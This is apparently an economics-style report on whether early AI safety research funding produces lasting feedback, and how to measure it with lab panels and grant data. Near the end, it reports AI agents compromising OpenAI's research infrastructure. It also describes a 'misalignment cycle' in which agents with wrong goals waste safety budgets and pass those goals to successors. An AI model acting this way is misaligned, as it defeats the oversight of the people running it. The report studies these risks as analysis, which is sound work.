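- X is the size of the lab's research staff.
- T(t) is a term for each half-year, which absorbs shared influences such as conference deadlines.
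- h(i) is the lab's fixed effect, and u(i,t) is everything else.

The equation for capability papers has the same form but its own coefficients. Aghion and colleagues called a result path dependence in direction only if a firm's clean stock raised its clean patents more than its dirty ones. By the same test, a lab's safety stock would have to raise its number of safety papers by a larger percentage than its number of capability papers.

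Controlling for staff keeps a company's growth from being counted as feedback. But if a good safety record attracts recruits, the control also removes some real feedback, so the researcher should report results with and without it.

The equation leaves out spillovers from other labs. In the car study, these differed between firms because their inventors worked in different countries. AI labs mostly read the same papers, so the stock each lab can draw on from the others is roughly the industry total minus its own. The half-year terms absorb the total, leaving only the lab's own stock, whose effect b already measures.

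### What ten labs can show

Ten labs over eight years give 80 lab-years. In the simple equation where this year's output depends on last year's, the standard error of the estimated feedback r is about

√[(1 − r²) / 80]

With 80 lab-years of data and r = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.75/80), or about 0.10. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so a study this size could tell feedback of 0.5 from zero. Telling 0.5 from 0.3 would take about 150 lab-years.

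Nickell's bias is a bigger problem. With firm fixed effects and eight years of data, it is about −0.21, twice the standard error. Fernández-Val and Weidner (2017), in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models*, calculate that when the bias equals the standard error, a 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value less than 83 percent of the time. At twice the standard error, the same formula gives about 48 percent.

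Using half-years doubles the number of observations but adds little information, because neighbouring half-years resemble each other. Even if luck in one half-year is unrelated to luck in the next, the standard error for the yearly figure shrinks only to about 0.08 and the bias to about −0.15.

The usable sample is also smaller than 80 lab-years. xAI and Mistral started only in 2023, and four of the ten companies have no papers in the *AI Safety Index* and so provide no variation to analyse. With only the three labs that publish safety research every year, the standard error is 0.18.

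The equation with knowledge stocks is even harder to estimate. Suppose a lab usually publishes 10 safety papers a year, so its stock has settled at 50. A lucky year with 13 papers raises the stock by 6 percent. At the car study's elasticity of 0.31, this adds about 2 percent to the next year's output, or 0.2 papers, while chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about 3.

The next table extends this calculation to ten labs over eight years, assuming that the true elasticity is 0.31 and that the labs' output varies only by chance around a steady level.

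| | 20% yearly decay | 50% yearly decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Average fixed-effects estimate | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Lab-years needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect | 520 | 190 |

If the stock of past safety research decays at 20 percent, a study of ten labs would need 52 years of data. The uncorrected fixed-effects estimate would also have the wrong sign, so a researcher would conclude that past safety research strongly discourages more of it. Faster decay helps because the stock then changes more from year to year.

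Real labs have grown, so their stocks of past papers vary more and both errors are smaller than in the table. But much of that variation comes from decisions such as Anthropic's expansion, which may have raised its safety output for reasons unrelated to its past papers. The extra precision is useful only if the controls account for those reasons.

### Correcting the bias

Fernández-Val and Weidner describe a correction that estimates the bias from the data and subtracts it. They also show that in linear models, and in Poisson models like the car study's, the terms for each period add no bias of this kind, so only the lab effects need correcting.

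For the correction, the researcher has to choose how many periods one period's luck can keep affecting the stock, and the theory assumes that this number is small compared with the length of the panel. If the stock decays by 20 percent a year, a lucky year's papers keep half their weight after three years and 17 percent after eight, so no choice works well for an eight-year panel. At 50 percent decay, only an eighth of the weight is left after three years, and the correction is more believable.

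The split-panel jackknife, which compares the full panel with its two halves, avoids this choice but works best with long panels. *Identifying Latent Structures in Maternal Employment* (2020) used it with 73 periods. In simulations with eight periods, *Efficient Bias Correction for Cross-section and Panel Data* (2022) found that it removed less of the bias than two other corrections and gave much more variable estimates. *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* (2013) found that, with ten periods, a jackknife was less precise than a formula-based correction. Another version also splits the firms into halves, but *Debiased Inference for Dynamic Nonlinear Panels with Multi-dimensional Heterogeneities* (2023) notes that this version performs worse with few firms and few periods. For AI labs, the jackknife is better as a check than as the main estimate.

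### Borrowing information from other industries

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which is what the researcher believed beforehand and how firmly. A study of ten labs could base its prior on what economists have learned from thousands of patent holders in the car industry.

Suppose the corrected estimate for AI labs is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. A researcher who trusts the car study might start with a prior centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision gives 0.39. A sceptic whose prior has the same spread but is centred on zero gets 0.18.

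The data have less than a third of the weight in both cases, so the answer depends mostly on the prior. This is still better than a bare estimate of 0.6 if the researcher publishes the results under several priors, so readers can see how much the data moved each one. A prior from the car industry is also debatable, since safety papers don't earn money as clean cars do.

Bayesian methods can also let the strength of feedback differ between labs while pulling each lab's estimate toward the average. With ten labs, the data would provide little information about how much labs differ, so the estimate of that variation would again depend mostly on the prior.

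### Standard errors with few labs

Observations from the same lab aren't independent, so economists usually compute standard errors that treat each lab as one cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain when this method works and say there is no safe minimum number of clusters. It can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones, such as when one cluster is much larger than the rest.

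They recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for most studies. Its standard form takes the part of each lab's output that the regression doesn't explain, flips its sign at random for whole labs at a time, and re-estimates the regression on the altered data. Repeating this shows how large an estimate can arise when there is no true effect.

The wild cluster bootstrap randomly keeps or flips the sign of each lab's residuals. Ten labs allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of signs, which is enough for a reliable test at the 5 percent level. Five labs allow only 32, which is too few. Multiplying each lab's residuals by one of six values instead of two gives 7,776 combinations with five labs.

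The method is designed for linear regressions, and MacKinnon and colleagues say that little is known about the alternatives for count models. A researcher could therefore use the count equation for the main estimate and a linear version to test its significance. One example of a linear version is the car study's regression on the difference between the logarithms of clean and dirty patents.

All of these methods assume that the clusters are independent. That assumption is doubtful because AI labs write joint papers and hire each other's staff, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than any of them estimates.

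### Following researchers instead of labs

Data on individual researchers offer far more observations. For researcher j, who works at lab l in year t, the equation could be:

SAFE(j,t) = exp[ p × ln KP(j,t−1) + q × ln KL(l,t−1) + T(t) ] × h(j) × m(l) + u(j,t)

KP is the researcher's own stock of safety papers, and KL is the stock of papers by everyone else at the lab. The terms h(j) and m(l) absorb the lasting preferences of the person and the lab. The coefficient p measures feedback that people take with them when they move, and q measures feedback that stays at the lab, for example in its tools.

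Following 400 people for six years would give 2,400 observations. That should be enough to estimate p fairly well, because colleagues at the same lab have different histories. It would help much less with estimating q, because colleagues share nearly the same lab stock.

MacKinnon and colleagues use the Moulton factor to correct for correlation within clusters. Treating the observations as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (M − 1) × s, where M is the number of observations per cluster and s is their correlation within it. With 240 observations per lab and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 13, so the 2,400 observations are worth about 185 independent ones for estimating q.

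Researchers who change labs help separate m(l) from h(j), as long as they didn't move because their interests had changed. Researchers who stop publishing after a move are also a problem, because they may have left safety research or their new employer may not let them publish.

### Looking for an outside shock

The most convincing evidence would again come from an outside event that is unrelated to the researchers' own plans, starts and stops at known times, and affects later work only through the research it caused or prevented.

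The FTX Future Fund was a charity financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that it launched in February 2022, planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September 1. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that its staff resigned on November 10 and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

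The FTX Future Fund suddenly stopped paying grants in November 2022, for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. A researcher could compare people who had already received their whole grant with people who had been promised one and never got it. Neither group received money from the fund afterwards, so a lasting difference in their safety research would suggest feedback.

The comparison has several weaknesses. People who were paid early may have been the strongest applicants. People who lost a promised grant may have left the field because they couldn't pay their rent, which would make the lasting effect of a grant look larger than it was. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' money, so even people who had been paid may have worried about having to return their grants.

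The numbers are also small. According to a news digest from the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, of which just over $13 million went to university-linked projects. At least 20 researchers at top universities received more than $100,000 each. The fund supported many causes, and its grants included $10 million for a start-up working on Covid-19.

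Suppose 15 paid and 15 unpaid recipients did AI safety research, and that such researchers average about two papers a year with a standard deviation of two. The study could then reliably detect only a difference of about two papers a year, so the grant would have to double a person's output long after the money had gone. The collapse is a clean shock but probably too small to measure ordinary feedback. It also affected people who depend on grants, which the large labs don't.

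Many safety grants last a year or two. Grant holders know the end date in advance, and successful ones often get another grant, so the end of a grant isn't an outside event. The best comparison is between applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, as in the Italian study of start-ups. With 100 people on each side and the same assumptions as before, a study could detect a difference of about 0.8 papers a year.

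Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones would require a large funder willing to share its scores for both groups. Among the safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences, 120 credit funding from Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. Only Open Philanthropy seems to have funded enough research for this comparison.

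If a senior safety researcher leaves a lab for reasons unrelated to its plans, such as a serious illness or a refused visa, the lab loses some of its accumulated skill while its preferences stay the same. The best-known departures don't meet this condition, because the lab's attitude to safety could have caused both the departure and whatever the lab did next. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned shortly before the company dissolved the team, and the October 2026 dismissals arose from a dispute between the company and its safety staff.

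Even a suitable departure affects only one lab. MacKinnon and colleagues show that when only one cluster experiences an event, the usual standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. An alternative is randomization inference, which compares the lab's change with the changes at labs where nothing happened. If the affected lab changed the most out of ten, the probability of that happening by chance is one in ten, so a single departure among ten labs cannot produce a significant result at the 5 percent level. If two of the ten labs had departures, there would be 45 possible pairs, and the probability could be as low as 2 percent.

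### Checks that would expose a false result

Choosing among just two units, two decay rates, three definitions of safety and four bias corrections gives the researcher 48 possible versions of the study, and a few would probably look impressive by chance. Naming the main version before collecting the data removes the temptation to pick one of those.

A placebo test uses an outcome that past safety research shouldn't affect, such as a lab's papers on weather forecasting or its product announcements. If past safety research predicts those too, the equation is probably measuring the company's growth. Similarly, a grant that starts next year shouldn't predict this year's papers. If it does, funders are choosing people who were already doing more safety research.

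MacKinnon and colleagues describe another kind of placebo, which tests the standard errors. The researcher adds a randomly generated variable to the regression and repeats this many times. About 5 percent of these variables should appear significant at the 5 percent level. If 20 percent do, the study's standard errors are too small.

Researchers should also repeat the study, leaving out a different lab each time. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers in the *AI Safety Index*, so any of them could produce the result alone. If the estimate falls to zero without Anthropic, the result depends on Anthropic, and its founders' preferences could explain it as easily as feedback could.

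Errors in sorting papers are more dangerous when they persist at the same lab. Suppose a lab publishes exactly 5 safety papers every year while its capability papers grow, and the classifier wrongly counts a tenth of the capability papers as safety:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety papers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Capability papers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Papers counted as safety | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

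The measured stock of past research and the measured output rise together, so the regression estimates strong feedback even though there is none. A lab fixed effect doesn't remove the error, because the error grows with the lab.

Misclassification is likely because safety and capability papers share a vocabulary. Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "testing", "control" and "benchmarking", which capability papers also use, and then used a language model to filter the results, which rejected about two-thirds of them. To measure the remaining errors, people could re-sort a few hundred papers from each lab without seeing the lab's name or the year. If the error rate differs between labs or changes over time, researchers can correct the counts before estimating feedback.

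### What would count for feedback and what against

The strongest evidence for feedback would be extra safety research that continues after an outside push ends and shrinks gradually over the following years. In the lab data, a larger safety stock should increase safety papers by a larger percentage than capability papers. That estimate should change little after bias correction or when any one lab is left out. In the researcher data, people who join a lab with a large safety stock should then do more safety research than their own history predicts.

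If extra safety research stopped as soon as its funding did, that would be evidence against feedback. So would finding that the stock of past safety research predicts product announcements as well as it predicts safety papers. Feedback within labs would also look unlikely if researchers' mix of work stayed the same whichever lab they joined, though people could still be building on their own past work.

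To show that feedback is weaker at AI labs than at car makers, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below about 0.3. An estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.28 wouldn't show this, because it is compatible with an elasticity of 0.5, which is larger than the car study's. The lab data alone are unlikely to be precise enough for many years, so a clear negative result would probably have to come from a large grant programme that kept records of rejected applicants.

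## What does feedback imply for the value of early safety funding?

A funder deciding whether to give now or later can't wait years for a reliable estimate based on data from AI labs. In the meantime, economic theory and the car study's elasticities give a rough answer.

### When a temporary push is enough

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out when a temporary subsidy can permanently shift an economy from dirty to clean technology. Older climate models took technological progress as given. The best policy in those models, according to the review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, was a carbon tax that rises over time.

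In the 2012 model, an economy produces its output from a clean and a dirty input, such as renewable and fossil energy. In every period, each scientist chooses to improve whichever is more profitable. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage, however good it already is. As in the car makers' model, the more advanced technology attracts research through its larger market, but the less advanced one also attracts research because its output is scarcer and sells for a higher price.

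The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with the other. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in both fields, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where A_c and A_d are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of income that goes to machines, which is one third in the paper's numerical example.

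Suppose ε is 3, so the exponent is 4/3, and dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology. Clean research then earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty technology and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplies clean profits by about 2.5 moves them all to clean research. Once clean technology has caught up, clean research pays better without the subsidy, and the government can end it. If the government waits until dirty technology is three times as advanced, the subsidy has to multiply profits by about 4.3. It also has to last longer, because at the 2 percent yearly progress that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, closing a twofold gap takes 35 years and a threefold gap takes 55.

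In the example most sensitive to delay, with ε at 10 and a very low discount rate, waiting ten years reduces welfare as much as losing 8.5 percent of consumption in every period.

The result changes when the two inputs are poor substitutes. If ε is slightly above 1, a temporary subsidy still redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that buyers need both. Scientists then move to the backward technology without a subsidy until it catches up, and a temporary subsidy doesn't change what they research in the long run.

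If each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, feedback is strong, because a technology that is 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead when both fields get the same effort. In the car study, a firm with 10 percent more clean patents filed only about 3 percent more new ones.

### Are safety and capability research substitutes?

Much safety research seems to make existing products less harmful, whereas an electric car replaces a petrol car. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon doesn't replace the chatbot. Acemoglu and colleagues also model a similar case, in which clean research only reduces the pollution from existing machines. The subsidy then has to be permanent, because the clean technology never takes over the market.

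Some safety research may not need a subsidy. A company that gives an AI agent a week's work wants it to be both capable and trustworthy, and wouldn't buy a trustworthy agent that couldn't do the work. As models become more capable, unreliability limits what a lab can sell, so the lab has more reason to work on it, as the theory predicts for complements. But this applies only to problems that customers notice. Customers don't pay a lab to reduce risks that, like pollution, fall mostly on outsiders.

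An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the two kinds of research acting as complements. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks. Until August 6, most of the computing power in that stage for its newest model family, Astra, went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI couldn't resume normal training until that work was done.

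Safety and capability research still compete for the same computing power. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking abilities. The next week, computing power for Astra experiments fell by 59 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures don't separate safety from capability work, but they suggest that when a rule makes one project harder, researchers move its computing power to the next most useful project, whether or not that is a safety project.

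Safety and capabilities research therefore compete for a lab's budget but are partly complements in its products. The argument that one push can permanently redirect research requires them to be substitutes in products, so it gives little support to a one-off safety grant. Such a grant can still have lasting effects through skills, tools and reputation, and the car study's elasticities are the best available guide to the size of those effects.

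### How long a lead lasts

The figures in this part are new calculations from the car study's estimates, not published findings. They apply to AI labs only if past safety papers affect later safety research the way past clean patents affect later clean patenting.

Suppose a grant leaves a lab with a safety stock that is x percent larger than it would have been. A year later, the stock has an old part and a new part. Let s be the new part's share, which is the year's output divided by the stock. The old part is still x percent larger. The new part is b times x percent larger, where b is the feedback elasticity. The lead is therefore

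x × [(1 − s) + s × b] = x × [1 − s × (1 − b)]

If the lab's output is steady, each year's papers replace what the stock loses, so s equals the decay rate. With 20 percent decay and an elasticity of 0.293, the lead is multiplied each year by 1 − 0.2 × 0.707, or 0.859, so half of it is gone after 4.5 years.

The same assumptions give the total number of papers that result from one extra paper. The extra paper adds 1 to the stock, which leads to 0.2 × b further papers the next year. The extra stock shrinks by the factor above every year, so it sums to 1 / [0.2 × (1 − b)] over all years. Multiplying this sum by 0.2 × b gives b / (1 − b) further papers, or 1 / (1 − b) including the first. The decay rate cancels out because faster decay only means the further papers arrive sooner.

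The car study estimated the same equation in three ways and found elasticities of 0.293, 0.426 and 0.883. The table also has a case without feedback and a case that includes the effect of one firm's knowledge on others, with an elasticity of 0.266.

| Elasticity | Half-life, steady output | Total papers from one extra paper | Further papers in the first ten years | Half-life, output doubling yearly |
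|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 3.1 years | 1 | 0 | 0.8 years |
| 0.293 | 4.5 years | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 years |
| 0.426 | 5.7 years | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 years |
| 0.559 (0.293 + 0.266) | 7.5 years | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 years |
| 0.883 | 29 years | 8.5 | 1.6 | 9.5 years |

The highest elasticity probably reflects some lasting preference as well as feedback. Under the other two estimates, feedback inside a lab makes a grant 40 to 70 percent more valuable. A funder who would pay $100,000 for a safety paper with no later effects should be willing to pay $140,000 to $170,000 for one with them. This increase matters, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about whether the paper is any good or whether the lab would have written it anyway.

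Even the highest elasticity makes only a moderate difference within ten years. One extra paper eventually leads to 8.5 papers, but only 1.6 of the further papers appear in the first decade. Someone who expects the important decisions about AI to come within a few years should care much less about the difference between elasticities of 0.3 and 0.9 than someone who expects them in 2060.

### A lead in a growing field

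The number of safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences roughly doubled each year between 2019 and 2025. If output doubles and the stock decays by 20 percent each year, new papers make up 60 percent of the stock, so s is 0.6. A proportional lead then disappears much faster than it would in a steady field, as the last column of the table shows.

The lead can grow in absolute terms all the same. Take a field with a stock of 100 papers, a push that adds 10 papers in year 0 only, and an elasticity of 0.293:

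| Year | Stock without the push | Lead | Extra stock | Extra papers that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 5.8% | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.3% | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 800 | 1.9% | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1.1% | 17.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.6% | 20.3 | 6.2 |

By year 5 the push accounts for less than 1 percent of the field's knowledge, but the extra stock it created has doubled. The equation is multiplicative, so whatever makes the field double also doubles the few percent that the push added. If the newcomers bring their own skills and hardly use the earlier work, the extra papers never appear and the extra stock shrinks by 20 percent a year.

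Whether to give early therefore depends heavily on the field's growth rate. In a field that doubles yearly, the extra stock grows by 15 percent a year, so one paper now leads to 2.3 papers of extra stock six years later. In a steady field, it leads to 0.4. A funder who instead invests the money at 7 percent a year could fund 1.5 papers after six years, if the cost per paper stays the same, so of these two cases, giving early is better only in the field that doubles yearly.

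The labs fall in between. By the Future of Life Institute's count, safety papers at nine companies grew by about 37 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, a proportional lead halves in two years and the extra stock shrinks by 3 percent a year, so waiting looks better. Waiting looks better still if safety knowledge becomes outdated quickly. With 50 percent annual decay, the extra stock shrinks by 6 percent a year even in a field that doubles every year.

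All of this counts only the stock at the end. It gives no credit for whatever harm the early papers prevented on the way.

### What early funding did for AI safety

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the most visible funder at the three conferences, credited in 120 safety papers.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available (16 percent) did. Papers with such backing increased 30-fold, while those without it increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The starting numbers are tiny and the search missed some backers, but neither could reverse the trend.

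Early funding may have started a field that then grew by itself. On this account, funders paid for the first papers, the researchers they supported trained others, and by the time universities took an interest there were methods to copy and problems to solve. But the field could also have grown without that funding. The largest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT gave thousands of researchers a powerful but flawed system to study.

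The car study's elasticities suggest how much each reading could explain. With an elasticity of 0.559, doubling a field's stock of past research raises its output by 47 percent. Output must double for the field to keep doubling every year, so something other than past research must raise that higher output by a further 36 percent each year. That could be better models, public attention or more money.

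The same elasticity lets us roughly estimate the effect of the five backed papers from 2019. Given the field's growth rate, they made up about a third of its stock at the time. Without them, and with all else equal, the field would have published about 3 percent fewer papers in 2026, or roughly 35 out of 999. That is about seven papers in 2026 for each early one, which is an excellent return but a small part of the field.

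Early funding may have done more than this if it brought people into the field or persuaded academics that the subject was respectable, because paper counts don't measure either effect. It may have done less if funders chose researchers who would have written the same papers anyway.

### Spend now or later?

Writers on AI risk disagreed about the best time to do safety research long before anyone could measure the field's growth. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that specific research on a distant risk is often worth less the earlier it happens, because people can't yet see the problem clearly. They might study the wrong risk, or solve by hand something that later tools make easy. He thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

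Ord made exceptions for work that changes the field's course, improves people's abilities or increases the amount of later work. An hour spent bringing people into the field might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence. Ord thought early technical research was worth doing mainly for these indirect effects, such as giving a subject the academic credibility that attracts others. This argument relies on feedback, so its strength depends on b.

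Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives after 20 to 70 years. Both of its models assume that each doubling of effort raises the chance of success by about the same amount, so extra work matters most where little other work will be done.

The first model has no feedback. Cotton-Barratt used median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work on it was 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable. In the second model, a 1 percent increase in the work done so far remains a 1 percent increase forever. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem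 has already had, and the late one had 3 times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable.

Feedback alone reverses the answer. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. For a distant problem, the car study's elasticities imply that the truth is near the first model, because a lead with a half-life of 4.5 years shrinks by 95 percent in twenty years.

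Later models address how fast funders should spend. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model all donors as a single funder who can save money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. In their model, research can lose value as methods change, much as a knowledge stock does. They recommended spending 5 to 35 percent of available capital each year, when donors were spending at most 3 percent. Both ends of that range assume human-level AI is hard to make safe. The 35 percent figure applies if it is likely by 2030, and the 5 percent figure applies if it is likely to arrive around 2050.

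Their model also lets research become cheaper or more expensive as the stock of past research grows, which is the closest it comes to feedback. When past research makes new research cheaper, the best plan is to spend faster now. The same is true when it makes new research more expensive, a result that Cook and Corlouer left for later work. The model therefore doesn't show that feedback favours early spending.

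The blog post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model of all safety donors together, in which the best spending rate stays below 5 percent a year even if human-level AI comes soon. The post says the model isn't correct, though it may be right in the ways that matter. The two models disagree sevenfold about the same decision, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

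The practical arguments for early giving don't depend on a model. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that new organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and labs, that new staff take time to become useful, and that the first to arrive set the agenda. Money that arrives in 2028 or 2029 may be too late to help with these. Money saved for later can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role, and FTX filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after they published.

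The main argument for waiting is now that much more money is coming. The Counterfactual, a blog, notes that the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity and that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If even a small part of this goes to safety research, a grant today will be a tiny share of the total. But it could still influence what the larger sums fund, which Ord would call course setting, by showing which problems are tractable and training the people who will advise the new donors.

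Coefficient Giving, the largest existing funder, has decided to speed up. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from this calendar year. They include its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also describes a narrow window in which donors can have an unusually large effect. If that's right, feedback hardly matters for the decision, and the grants have to be worth making for the work they fund directly. In a steady field with an elasticity of 0.293, one extra paper leads to only about 0.1 further papers within two years, and even in a field that doubles yearly it leads to about 0.8.

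### When AI agents do the research

The arguments for feedback in labs mostly assume that people do the research and learn from it, but that is changing quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Researchers also delegated different tasks over those months, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

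Agents probably weaken feedback through human skill. If an agent can write the code and find the bugs, a lab with no safety experience can start almost as easily as one with years of it. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Anyone with an agent could now get knowledge that only a few experienced people used to have.

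The change is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in the code that runs finished models. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement. So experience in choosing good questions may stay valuable longer than experience in answering them, though one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. An early grant that teaches someone which safety problems matter may therefore have more lasting effects than one that teaches a programming method.

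Tools could become a stronger source of feedback. When a lab built a test for deceptive behaviour in 2023, only a few people used it, and now thousands of agents can run it every day. A lab that has such tests can put its agents to work on safety immediately, while a lab without them has to build them first. But agents can also help build the tests and copy whatever other labs publish, so some of this advantage would spread to competitors.

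Faster research also makes old research outdated sooner. According to The Rundown AI, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance explained most of the acceleration. If safety knowledge becomes outdated as fast as the models it describes, its decay rate would rise from 20 percent a year to about 35 percent. The half-life of a lead in a steady field would then fall from 4.5 years to 2.5.

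As agents take over research, the choice of what they work on becomes more important. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that people still set the overall direction of research at the leading labs. Once agents do the work, whoever allocates the computing power can move a thousand of them from capability to safety research in an afternoon, or back again. A lab's past work would then constrain its direction less than it does now, and the lasting preferences of its managers would matter more. For a funder, this favours changing what managers want, or what the law requires of them, over building up a safety team.

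Cheap agents also strengthen the case for saving some money, since a dollar may buy far more safety research in 2028 than it does today. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to be able to do safety research too. But people will have to check the results, and too few may be able to do that unless someone pays to train them now.

Pistillo and colleagues also describe how agents could make past research matter more. They expect labs to start letting agents decide research direction. An agent with the wrong goals could waste the safety budget on useless experiments, or train its successors to share those goals, with each generation more capable than the last. They call this a "misalignment cycle". It is feedback in the strict sense, because the safety research a lab did before handing over control would affect what its agents choose to research afterwards.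 An elasticity estimated from car patents can't capture this effect, because cars play no part in deciding what their manufacturers research.
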